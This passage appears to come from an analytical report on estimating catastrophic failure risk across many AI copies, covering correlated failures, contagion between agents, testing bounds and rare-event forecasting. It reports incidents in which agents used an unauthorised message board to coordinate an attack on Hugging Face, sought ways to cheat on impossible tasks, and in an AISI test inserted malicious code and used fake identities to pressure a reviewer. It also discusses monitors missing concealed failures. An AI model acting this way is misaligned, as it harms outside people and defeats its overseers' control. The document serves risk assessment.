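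Copies are a poor unit for a service like ChatGPT, because one copy can serve many people. If each copy answered 1,000 queries an hour, the service would need about 140,000 copies on average, and the limit would be 1 in 14 million per copy-year. If better software let each copy answer 10,000 queries an hour, the service would need only a tenth as many copies, and the limit per copy-year would be ten times looser, though the limit per query would not change. Queries are therefore the better unit for failures that particular inputs trigger. Hours may be better for an agent whose behaviour drifts the longer it works without supervision.

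Every conversion also assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the exposure. Butler and Finelli warn that if the chance of failure changes during a mission, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in the mission. Similarly, the FAA's guidance says that when a failure matters only in one phase of a flight, such as landing, engineers must assess the risk in that phase and may not average it over the whole flight.

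The same precaution makes sense for AI agents. Suppose an agent can cause a catastrophe only while it has administrator access to a power grid, which it has for 1% of its running time. The running example's limit of 1 in 870 billion per hour then allows a risk of 1 in 8.7 billion per hour with access. If the operator later extends access to 10% of the agent's running time, the population risk rises tenfold, even though the number of copies and the hours they run stay the same.

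## Correcting for copies that fail together

The risk calculations above assumed that copies fail independently. But copies of one model may have a shared flaw, a defect present in every copy because they all come from the same weights or training. One copy's failure may also cause others. Both kinds of dependence can change the population risk a great deal, but in different ways.

### The same average with and without a shared flaw

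If each of the million copies has an independent one in a million chance of failing in a year, one copy fails on average, the chance of at least one failure is 63% and the chance of ten or more is about one in ten million. If all the risk instead comes from one shared flaw, and its trigger, perhaps a new kind of input, reaches either every copy or none, the average is still one failure a year. But the chance of any failure is then one in a million, and when it happens all million copies fail at once.

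Most real populations probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If a tenth of each copy's risk comes from the shared flaw, the flaw takes every copy with a chance of one in 10 million, and the remaining risk produces 0.9 separate failures a year on average. The chance of at least one failure is then

1 − (1 − 10^-7) × e^(−0.9) ≈ 59%.

The table gives the results for other mixtures.

| Part of each copy's risk that is shared | Chance of at least one failure | Chance that every copy fails |
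|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 59% | 1 in 10 million |
| 50% | 39% | 1 in 2 million |
| 90% | 9.5% | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 99% | 1.0% | About 1 in a million |
| All | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Sharing risk between copies makes the per-copy requirement much easier to meet only if they share almost all of it. Even with 90% of the risk shared, the limit in the running example loosens only from about 1 in 100 million per copy to about 1 in 10 million.

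A shared flaw matters much more for mass failure, even when it accounts for only a tenth of each copy's risk. If irreversible harm requires a thousand hostile copies, independent failures will practically never reach that threshold at these rates, so almost all the danger comes from the shared flaw.

### An unknown failure rate common to every copy

A shared flaw might only make each copy somewhat more likely to fail, rather than making them all fail at once. To allow for this, let θ be the chance that a copy fails during the year. All the copies have the same θ, but the assessor does not know its value. For any given θ, the copies fail independently.

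Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that θ is 0.1 in a million and a 10% chance that it is 9.1 in a million. Her average for θ is still one in a million. The chance of at least one failure among the million copies is 9.5% if the lower rate is right and 99.99% if the higher rate is right. Weighting these by her confidence gives 19%, compared with 63% for independent copies with the same average. But the chance of ten or more failures is 4.3%, compared with one in ten million for independent copies.

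The direction of these changes does not depend on the example. For n copies, the chance that none fails is (1 − θ)^n. Plotted against θ, this curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards. For any convex curve, the average of its values at several points is at least as high as its value at the average point. If E stands for the average over the assessor's uncertainty and p is the average of θ, then

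E[(1 − θ)^n] ≥ (1 − p)^n.

Uncertainty about a common rate therefore makes it more likely that no copy fails, and so less likely that at least one does. It also raises the chance that every copy fails, because that chance, θ^n, is convex too.

Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that the model fits any infinite sequence of yes-or-no events that an assessor regards as interchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to her. Copies with the same weights doing similar work are a natural example.

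As the number of copies grows without limit, (1 − θ)^n shrinks to zero if θ is above zero but stays at 1 if θ is exactly zero. The chance of at least one failure therefore approaches the probability that θ is above zero. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a design cannot fail in the stated way, and thinks there is a 10% chance that θ is 1 in 100,000. The chance of at least one failure is then 10% for both a million copies and a billion. The probability that θ is exactly zero, known as the probability of perfection, needs its own justification.

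Under this model, one failure is also evidence that every other copy is more likely to fail. If the assessor who was 90% sure of the lower rate learns that a randomly chosen copy has failed, her confidence in the higher rate should rise from 10% to 91%, and she should expect about eight failures among the other copies instead of one. She would then have good reason to suspend all the copies while she looks for the cause, which would be an overreaction if failures were independent.

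### Separate limits for shared and separate failures

Dividing the target by the number of copies does not account for copies that fail together. An assessor could instead give half of the 1 in 100 target to failures from a shared flaw and half to separate failures. The chance of a failure from a shared flaw would then have to be below 1 in 200 for the whole population, and the chance of a separate failure below about 1 in 200 million for each copy. If the population grew from one million to ten million, the second limit would tighten to about 1 in 2 billion, while the first would stay at 1 in 200.

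An even split probably allows too much risk from the shared flaw, because a million simultaneous failures could do far more damage than one. If harm rises in proportion to the number of copies that fail, the simplest societal risk curve would require a failure of all million copies to be a million times less likely than a single failure. The limit on the shared flaw would then be about 1 in 200 million for the whole population. But if one hostile copy is enough to cause human extinction, a million can do no more harm, and the distinction between single and simultaneous failures no longer matters.

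### Failures that spread

Copies can also fail together because they communicate. Suppose each failure causes R other failures on average. Those cause R² more, then R³, and so on. If R is below one, the average size of the whole cluster, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

At an R of 0.5 the average cluster has two failures, at 0.9 it has ten, and at 0.99 it has a hundred. The table assumes that a million copies produce an average of one spontaneous failure a year, and that the number of spontaneous failures and the number of further failures each failure causes both follow Poisson distributions.

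| R | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 63% | About 1 in 10 million |
| 0.5 | 2 | 63% | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 63% | 19% |

Spread between copies does not make a first failure less likely, so it lacks the compensating effect of a shared flaw. The formula no longer applies once R exceeds one, because a cluster can then keep growing until it runs out of copies to affect. Some clusters still die out early by chance, including about a fifth of them when R is 2.

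Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, describe this as an epidemic in which rare spontaneous failures start an outbreak, communication spreads it, and correction or isolation ends it. To test how readily agents continue harmful work already under way, they gave agents in 20 simulated tasks a history of unsafe actions, written by a modified model, and told them to continue. Across four set-ups, agents took harmful actions in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% of tasks with the unsafe history. Rates with the unsafe history were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers simply asked for the harmful action.

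If an affected agent passes its work to just one other agent, those rates would put R between 0.4 and 0.95, and the average cluster between 1.7 and 20 failures. If it passes its work to three others, R exceeds one even at the lowest rate. These figures are only illustrations, because the experiment did not measure how many agents a failure reaches in practice or track a failure along a chain of agents. Twenty tasks are also too few to measure the rate of rare spontaneous failures. And an agent may treat an unsafe plan differently when the plan comes from another agent's message instead of the agent's own history.

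A constant R may be too simple. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how likely an agent was to adopt a claim as more of its peers endorsed it. The likelihood followed an S-shaped curve, low at first and then rising steeply past a threshold. Claims spread further among agents in tightly connected clusters than among randomly connected agents, and consensus was far harder to remove than to establish. If unsafe plans spread in the same way, a test with one failing agent could show an R near zero even though several failing agents would start a cascade.

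Better instructions may not be enough to stop misalignment from spreading between agents. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that agents with default instructions drifted towards antisocial behaviour while playing games that set individual gain against the common good. Repeating the agents' original instructions often made the drift worse, but reinforcing the model's existing traits reduced it.

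### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents gave a real example of dependent failures in July 2026, when they attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those later joined the attack. More than 50 agents found the board within hours of its first message. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

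The agents also had much in common before they communicated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident primarily to one internal research model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the same name that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Many of the agents had also received tasks that were accidentally impossible, which gave them a similar reason to look for a way to cheat.

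An assessor who multiplied one agent's chance of joining by the number of agents would have missed most of this. But the counts don't show how much of the dependence came from shared weights, similar tasks or communication. They also don't give a value for R, because OpenAI launched further batches of agents during the incident and agents could discover the board without an invitation. OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation, so the counts are weak evidence of how often agents would join such an attack in ordinary use.

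### Whether using different models would help

A developer could reduce its reliance on one set of weights by running two models with half a million copies each. Suppose each model independently has a one in a million chance per year of a flaw that makes all its copies fail. The chance that at least one model fails in a given year is then about two in a million, twice the chance with a single model, while the chance that both fail is one in a trillion. Using two models therefore increases the danger if one failing model is enough for a catastrophe, but greatly reduces it if people can survive the failure of half the copies.

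Even slight dependence removes most of that benefit. If a tenth of each model's risk comes from a flaw they share, such as the same gap in their training data, the chance that both fail is about one in 10 million, which is 100,000 times higher than if they failed independently.

Software engineers have faced this problem since at least the 1980s. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a computer takes the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They asked students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each of the 27 resulting programs had to pass 200 random tests before running on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27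 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. Yet programs failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight of them failed at once.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. A replication with AI programmers has since produced the same main result. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.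 Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. They had to find the smallest circle around three points but used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

Using different agent systems did not reliably prevent programs from failing together. Among pairs of faulty programs from different systems, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same tests. Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have averaged less than one failure in the million tests.

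The experiment used only one specification, but a broader study also suggests that programs do not fail independently. Campos (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement in reliability that would be expected if they failed independently, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figure fell below 30%.

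### Why separate designs fail on the same inputs

Some inputs are hard for every program. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each of two programs fails on 10% of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each program then fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs overall. If their failures on hard inputs are independent, both fail on 1 in 100 hard inputs, which is 1 in 10,000 of all inputs. This is a hundred times higher than the 1 in a million you would get by multiplying their overall failure rates.

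Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies this reasoning to an AI system that checks another's work, using a model that Eckhardt and Lee developed for separately written software. Let b(x) be the chance that the builder makes a mistake on input x, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses it. The average chance that a mistake gets through is

E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t).

The covariance term, Cov(b, t), is positive when inputs that are hard for the builder also tend to be hard for the checker. Buying the checker from a different company does not guarantee a covariance of zero, since both companies may have trained on the same public data. Ghanem suggests comparing how often a checker misses the builder's own mistakes with how often it misses mistakes planted by someone else. A ratio of the first rate to the second well above one would show that the builder and checker tend to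 fail together.

Models trained separately on the same data can still fail together. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) distinguish errors caused by the data from errors caused by random choices during training. Retraining with new random choices can help with the second kind. It cannot help if the data omit a rare situation, because every model trained on them lacks the same information. If a situation makes up 1 in 10,000 of the cases a developer samples from, a random sample of 10,000 training examples has a 37% chance of missing it. The developer would need about 46,000 examples to reduce that chance to 1%.

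### Correlated errors in current models

The largest measurements come from multiple-choice questions, which show whether two models choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, with more answers to choose from, the figures were 42% and 13%.

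Kim and colleagues found that models agreed on more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, even after the researchers allowed for these similarities, which is a reason to doubt that better models will check one another more reliably. When one model was used to grade others, it tended to overstate the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted mistakes it would have made itself.

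They also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were random and independent. Some of this agreement between models may be justified, however, because several models can correctly judge the same applicant unsuited to the job.

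Choosing models that differ from each other might reduce the problem. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well a compression program could shrink their answers together, since answers with similar patterns compress better. They then measured shared errors on ten separate benchmarks, on a scale where zero is the level expected by chance. The least similar pairs scored 0.086 and the most similar 0.167. Comparing the models by the meaning of their answers showed almost no such difference. The overall association between compression-based diversity and shared errors was modest (a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for ability and similarity of meaning), and even the most diverse pairs failed together more than chance would predict.

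Correlation can also persist when models act instead of answering questions. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of their trades that was not a response to a gap between the price and the asset's true value. If this part has variance σ² for each of N agents and an average correlation of ρ between them, the variance of their average is

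(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

As N grows, the first term disappears and the second remains. Ross and colleagues found that the remaining variance was about half that of a single model, so adding agents could remove only the other half. Pairs of more capable models were more correlated, but pairs from the same company were not significantly more correlated than other pairs. With only 21 pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a company effect like the one Kim and colleagues found.

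In simulated markets, the effect of AI agents' tendency to act alike depended on the information they received. When the information was accurate, prices stayed closer to the asset's true value as more of the traders were AI agents. When every agent received the same false commentary and all the traders were AI agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times what it was with traders who bought and sold at random. Each simulated market used only one AI model, so these results do not test whether a mixture of models would be safer.

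### Disagreement over how to measure dependence

All these comparisons require a baseline for how often models would fail together if they were independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author, Nikhil Garg, with the earlier study of correlated errors, shows that the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Jo and colleagues reanalysed similar multiple-choice data with a baseline that allowed some questions to be harder than others. Much of the apparent correlation between models then disappeared, and for some pairs the correlation became slightly negative.

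The measured correlation also depends on which models the researchers include. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated, because the method treated a question they all failed as hard, not as evidence that they were alike. The correlation among OpenAI's models emerged as the researchers added models from other companies, some of which answered those questions correctly. A lack of measured correlation may therefore mean only that the sample isn't diverse enough to reveal it.

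Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. For any joint probabilities of models' right and wrong answers, there are hidden success rates given which the answers are independent. The unknown θ is the equivalent of those rates for copies of one model. The copies fail independently given θ, but an assessor who does not know θ must still treat their failures as correlated.

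The critique therefore weakens claims about why models fail together more than estimates of how often they do. If every model fails on the same hard input, people suffer all the failures at once, whether the cause is the input or the models' similarity. The cause matters when choosing a remedy. Replacing one model with another may help if the models share a quirk of training, but it will do little if the task is too hard for all of them.

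A more serious limitation is that the experiments measure common mistakes, such as wrong answers and faulty programs, while an assessor worries about rare catastrophes. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. If two systems each fail once in a million uses, independence implies that they fail together once in a trillion. A tester would need trillions of paired trials to check this directly.

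Without such evidence, an assessor should calculate the risk for a range of assumptions. Suppose that, in the example with one failure a year on average, she knows only that between 10% and 90% of each copy's risk is shared. The chance of at least one failure could be as high as 59%, and the chance that every copy fails as high as 1 in 1.1 million. No single mixture produces both figures, but she should plan for both because she does not know which mixture is correct. If the copies can also influence one another, she has to add an allowance for failures that spread between them.

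## Measuring failure rates by testing and monitoring

The most direct way to find out whether a system meets a failure limit, such as 1 in 100 million per copy per year, is to run the system many times and count the failures. When the failures are catastrophes, assessors hope to count none, so they need to know how much evidence a failure-free record provides that the system meets the limit.

### The rule of three

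Suppose testers run m independent trials, each with the same unknown chance p of failure. All of them succeed with probability (1 − p)^m. An assessor can ask how large p would have to be for such a clean record to have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^m = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/m ≈ 3/m.

After m trials without a failure, statisticians call 3/m a 95% upper bound on the failure probability p, because a clean record would have only about a 5% chance if p were 3/m, and less if p were larger. This shortcut is called the rule of three. After 3,000 failure-free trials, the bound is 1 in 1,000.

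This 95% means that a system worse than the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). It is not the probability that a system meets the bound given that it passed. If developers submitted only systems worse than the bound, every system that passed would be worse than the bound.

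In the running example, demonstrating the limit of 1 in 100 million per copy per year would take 300 million failure-free copy-years, 300 times the planned exposure. In general, to show by testing alone that n units of exposure carry a population risk of at most P, testers need about 3n/P failure-free units. A target P of 1 in 10 requires 30 times the planned exposure, and a target of 1 in 100,000 requires 300,000 times. Even if all million copies ran for a full year without a failure, testers could only bound the annual failure rate at 3 in a million per copy. At that rate, the million copies would have a 95% chance of at least one failure in the following year.

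One failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/m, and two raise it to about 6.3/m. If the developer then retrains the model to remove the flaw, the earlier trials were of a different model, so strictly the count of trials has to start again.

Shared flaws are harder to test for. If a trigger reaches either every copy or none, testing a million copies over the same year amounts to one trial. Under the earlier division of the target, the chance of such a failure across the population can be at most 1 in 200 a year. By the rule of three, showing that this limit is met would take 600 failure-free years, however many copies ran. Testers could shorten this by simulating unusual conditions, but they could only simulate conditions they had thought of.

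### Test time and cheap copies

Butler and Finelli used a similar calculation in 1993 to argue that nobody could measure the reliability of life-critical flight software. A system with a 10^-9 chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or over a million years, between failures. Testing 10,000 units at once would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure, and testers could rarely afford more than ten units. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement would take about three times the average wait for a first failure.

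Finding and fixing bugs during the test doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. They extended the trend and calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

AI developers can test thousands of copies in parallel, paying only for the computing. A million copies would complete 10 billion hours of testing in about 14 months. Developers may also be able to give each copy inputs faster than it would receive them in real use. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system normally receives one input a month and testers can run one every tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. They warned that systems with infrequent inputs usually need longer to process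 each one. Developers can easily send queries to a chatbot faster, but an agent's task may involve waiting for people to reply.

Testers can reduce the amount of testing much further if they know when a failure could be catastrophic. In the earlier example of an agent with administrator access to a power grid for 1% of its running time, they need to test only the hours with access. That reduces the requirement from 300 million copy-years to 3 million, which is still three times the planned exposure. This reduction is valid only if nobody has overlooked another way the agent could cause a catastrophe.

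With enough computing power, the number of trials may no longer be the main obstacle. The tests also have to resemble real use, and someone has to recognise the failures.

### What a clean record can miss

If one real task in 1,000 triggers a flaw but no test task does, testers can run a billion failure-free tests and report an upper bound of 3 in a billion on the failure rate. That bound would be correct for the test tasks, but the failure rate on real tasks would be more than 300,000 times higher.

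Undetected failures have a similar effect. If testers recognise only a fraction d of failures, the bound becomes 3/(d × m), so a monitor that catches one in ten requires ten times as many trials to reach the same bound. The assessor also has to know d, which is hardest to estimate for a system that conceals what it has done. Planting known failures and counting how many the monitor finds provides a partial check.

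False alarms can also inflate the estimated failure rate. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless outputs and the true failure rate is 1 in a million, there will be about a hundred false alarms for each real failure. Unless a person checks each flagged output, the estimate will be about a hundred times too high.

Developers can keep counting after release, when the tasks are real, by using a monitor to count warning signs, since it cannot usefully count catastrophes. Anthropic's live monitor, for instance, blocked about one agent decision in 47,000, which would be roughly 255,000 blocked decisions a year. If investigators established that none of those would have led to a catastrophe, the rule of three would put the share of blocked decisions that end in catastrophe below 1 in 85,000, whereas the illustrative target for that population requires about 1 in 25 million. The gap is again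 a factor of about 300, because counting warning signs adds no exposure. Warning signs are more useful if someone can separately estimate how often they escalate, for example by staging them under controlled conditions.

### Combining tests with earlier beliefs

Unlike classical bounds, Bayesian inference takes into account what an assessor knew before the tests. She first states how likely she thinks each possible failure rate is, which is called her prior, and then updates it with the test results. For very rare failures, the prior strongly affects the answer, and few people can justify a complete prior.

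Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is below some engineering goal. The method then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the tests. For a failure-free record, the worst prior places all the favourable belief exactly at the goal g and the rest just above the required bound b. If her initial confidence in the goal is c, the number of failure-free trials she needs for 95% confidence in the bound is about

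ln(19 × (1 − c)/c) / (b − g).

The 19 comes from the odds of 95 to 5 that she wants to reach.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. An earlier RAND Corporation study had calculated, in line with the rule of three, that a car would need 275 million fatality-free miles to show with 95% confidence that it matched them. The 2019 paper set a goal 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who was already 90% sure that the cars met this goal would need only 69 million miles to show the same thing, while one who was 10% sure would need 476 million. In both cases, no amount of driving could support a claim that the cars were safer than the goal.

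In the running example, suppose the assessor is already 90% sure that each copy's chance of catastrophic failure is below 1 in 100 million per year. To reach 95% confidence, she would need about 75 million failure-free copy-years instead of 300 million. In the worst case, a failure-free year for all million copies would multiply the odds in favour of the bound by only 1.01. She would have to start at 94.95% to reach 95% after one such year, so nearly all her confidence would have to come from other evidence.

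### When more successes reduce confidence

The formula still assumes that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao removed this assumption by allowing a small chance that one success makes another more likely. In the most extreme case, a system that passes the first test passes all the others. A system with a failure rate slightly above a bound of 1 in 10,000 could then have about a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

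As a simplified example, suppose an assessor thinks there is a 60% chance that the failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and a 35% chance that it is 1 in 1,000, with independent tests in both cases. She gives the remaining 5% to the possibility that the rate in real use is 1 in 1,000 but the tests can never reveal it. The table shows her confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

| Failure-free tests | Confidence, allowing for uninformative tests | Confidence, ignoring that possibility |
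|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 92% | Over 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 82% | Practically 100% |
| 1 million | 0.05% | Practically 100% |

At first, the successes are evidence against the 1 in 1,000 failure rate. But after a million tests, even a system with a rate of 1 in 100,000 should have failed about ten times, so a perfect record suggests that something is wrong with the tests. Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall in confidence with more general priors, and they concluded that assuming independence can make estimates extremely optimistic. They mention that tests could mislead in this way if they are easier than real use or if the procedure for judging answers misses failures.

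The eventual collapse depends on a pessimistic prior that gives no probability to the system having no relevant flaw. If the assessor moved half of her 60% to a failure rate of exactly zero, her confidence would settle at about 86%. The decline is better treated as a reason to investigate the tests than as proof that the system is bad. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, add that an assessor can sometimes be more confident after a few failures than after none. In the example, one isolated failure among 100,000 tests would show that the tests can reveal failures, and the assessor would become almost certain that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

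### Forecasting from near misses

Counting failures wastes information, because it treats a query that almost produced a failure like one that was never close. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how close each query came. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce different outputs. The query's elicitation probability is the chance that one output shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model answers n queries once each, with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the aggregate risk is

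1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This is the compounding formula with a separate probability for each query. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a small evaluation is likely to miss the worst queries in a large deployment.

Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the evaluation. For each, they estimate the fraction of queries that score at least as high. They plot the logarithm of that fraction against the score, fit a straight line and extend it to rarer queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions.

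If the trend is a straight line, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the invented example below, it halves each time. The first two rows come from the evaluation, and the others are forecasts.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 1 in 490 million |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
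| 10,000 | 5 | 1 in 150 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 12 |
| 1 million | 1.25 | 1 in 3.5 |

An evaluation that took one output from each of 1,000 queries would probably find no failure here, even though the forecast is for a serious one within 100,000 queries.

Jones and colleagues' main experiments used 100,000 generated queries requesting instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of evaluation and deployment size, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

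Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, but some misses were so large that the average error across all combinations was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Many of these large errors must have involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02. In a more realistic test that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce harmful instructions more than half the time in 75% of cases.

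Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may find new uses for it. They suggest updating the forecast during deployment using recent real queries. The length of the extrapolation also matters. In the running example, with 50 queries per task, the million copies would answer 500 billion queries a year. A forecast from an evaluation of a million queries would have to span nearly six orders of magnitude, about twice as many as the longest forecast in the experiments.

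### Later tests of the forecasts

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic. The researchers forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

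They trace the errors to several causes. Random variation in the highest scores usually makes the forecast too high, which may help explain why fewer than half of the 2025 forecasts were too low. If the true pattern is curved, a straight line can err in either direction. But if deployment contains a rare kind of query that the evaluation lacks, the forecast will tend to be too low. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a dangerous request. Testers who try a million prompts will probably never send such a prompt, but users who send ten billion will send about 100. A difference between evaluation and deployment queries can cause even worse errors. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can look almost identical by standard measures and still give arbitrarily different worst cases in a large enough deployment.

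Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. Training against a measure can make the measure less reliable, because a model might leak the password later in its reply. To check this, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from both the original and trained versions of their four-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none. They trained no model with more than eight billion parameters, so it's unclear whether the method would work on the largest models.

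Other work has reduced the number of samples needed to measure elicitation probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) changed a model's internal activations to make harmful outputs more common, then corrected for the change. If the altered model produces a particular output 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one hundredth. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful output. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on another language model, which can make mistakes, to judge the outputs.

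Their results also show that sampling a single answer per query can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Another model, Phi-4, had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request, but a 19% chance when the request was closely paraphrased. Angell and colleagues could still predict the worst-case risk for unseen queries from a sample of 30% of the queries. However, they split one set of paraphrased requests at random, so they didn't test whether the prediction would hold if users began asking different things.

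*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the original model's internal signals to identify partly written answers that seem more likely to end in failure, and spends more of its samples on continuing those. This avoids the need for an altered model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts other techniques for estimating and exploring rare outputs, but its experiments measured the readability of children's stories, not safety failures.

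Researchers also need a fair way to compare such methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule for estimates of probabilities between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The score stays finite when a method wrongly gives an estimate of zero. Assessors can also set it to penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which suits a safety assessment.

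All these methods work best when a failure is a recognisable output that a model could produce in a single reply. For example, they may help an assessor estimate how often a model gives dangerous instructions. But a loss of human control would probably involve many actions over a long period, and nobody has a reliable way to score how close an ordinary query comes to causing one.

### Ten runs out of 122

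The August 2026 *Incident Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cybersecurity test in which capable agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the reviewer. The reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

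The observed rate is 8.2%. An exact 95% confidence interval would be 4.0% to 14.6% if the runs were independent and equally likely to include an unsanctioned act. Neither condition holds, because the runs used seven models and nearly all the unsanctioned acts came from one of them.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned acts | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
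| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | Below about 7% (rule of three) |

The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. All the intervals are therefore probably too narrow. If the 122 runs provided only as much information as 30 independent ones, the overall interval would be roughly twice as wide.

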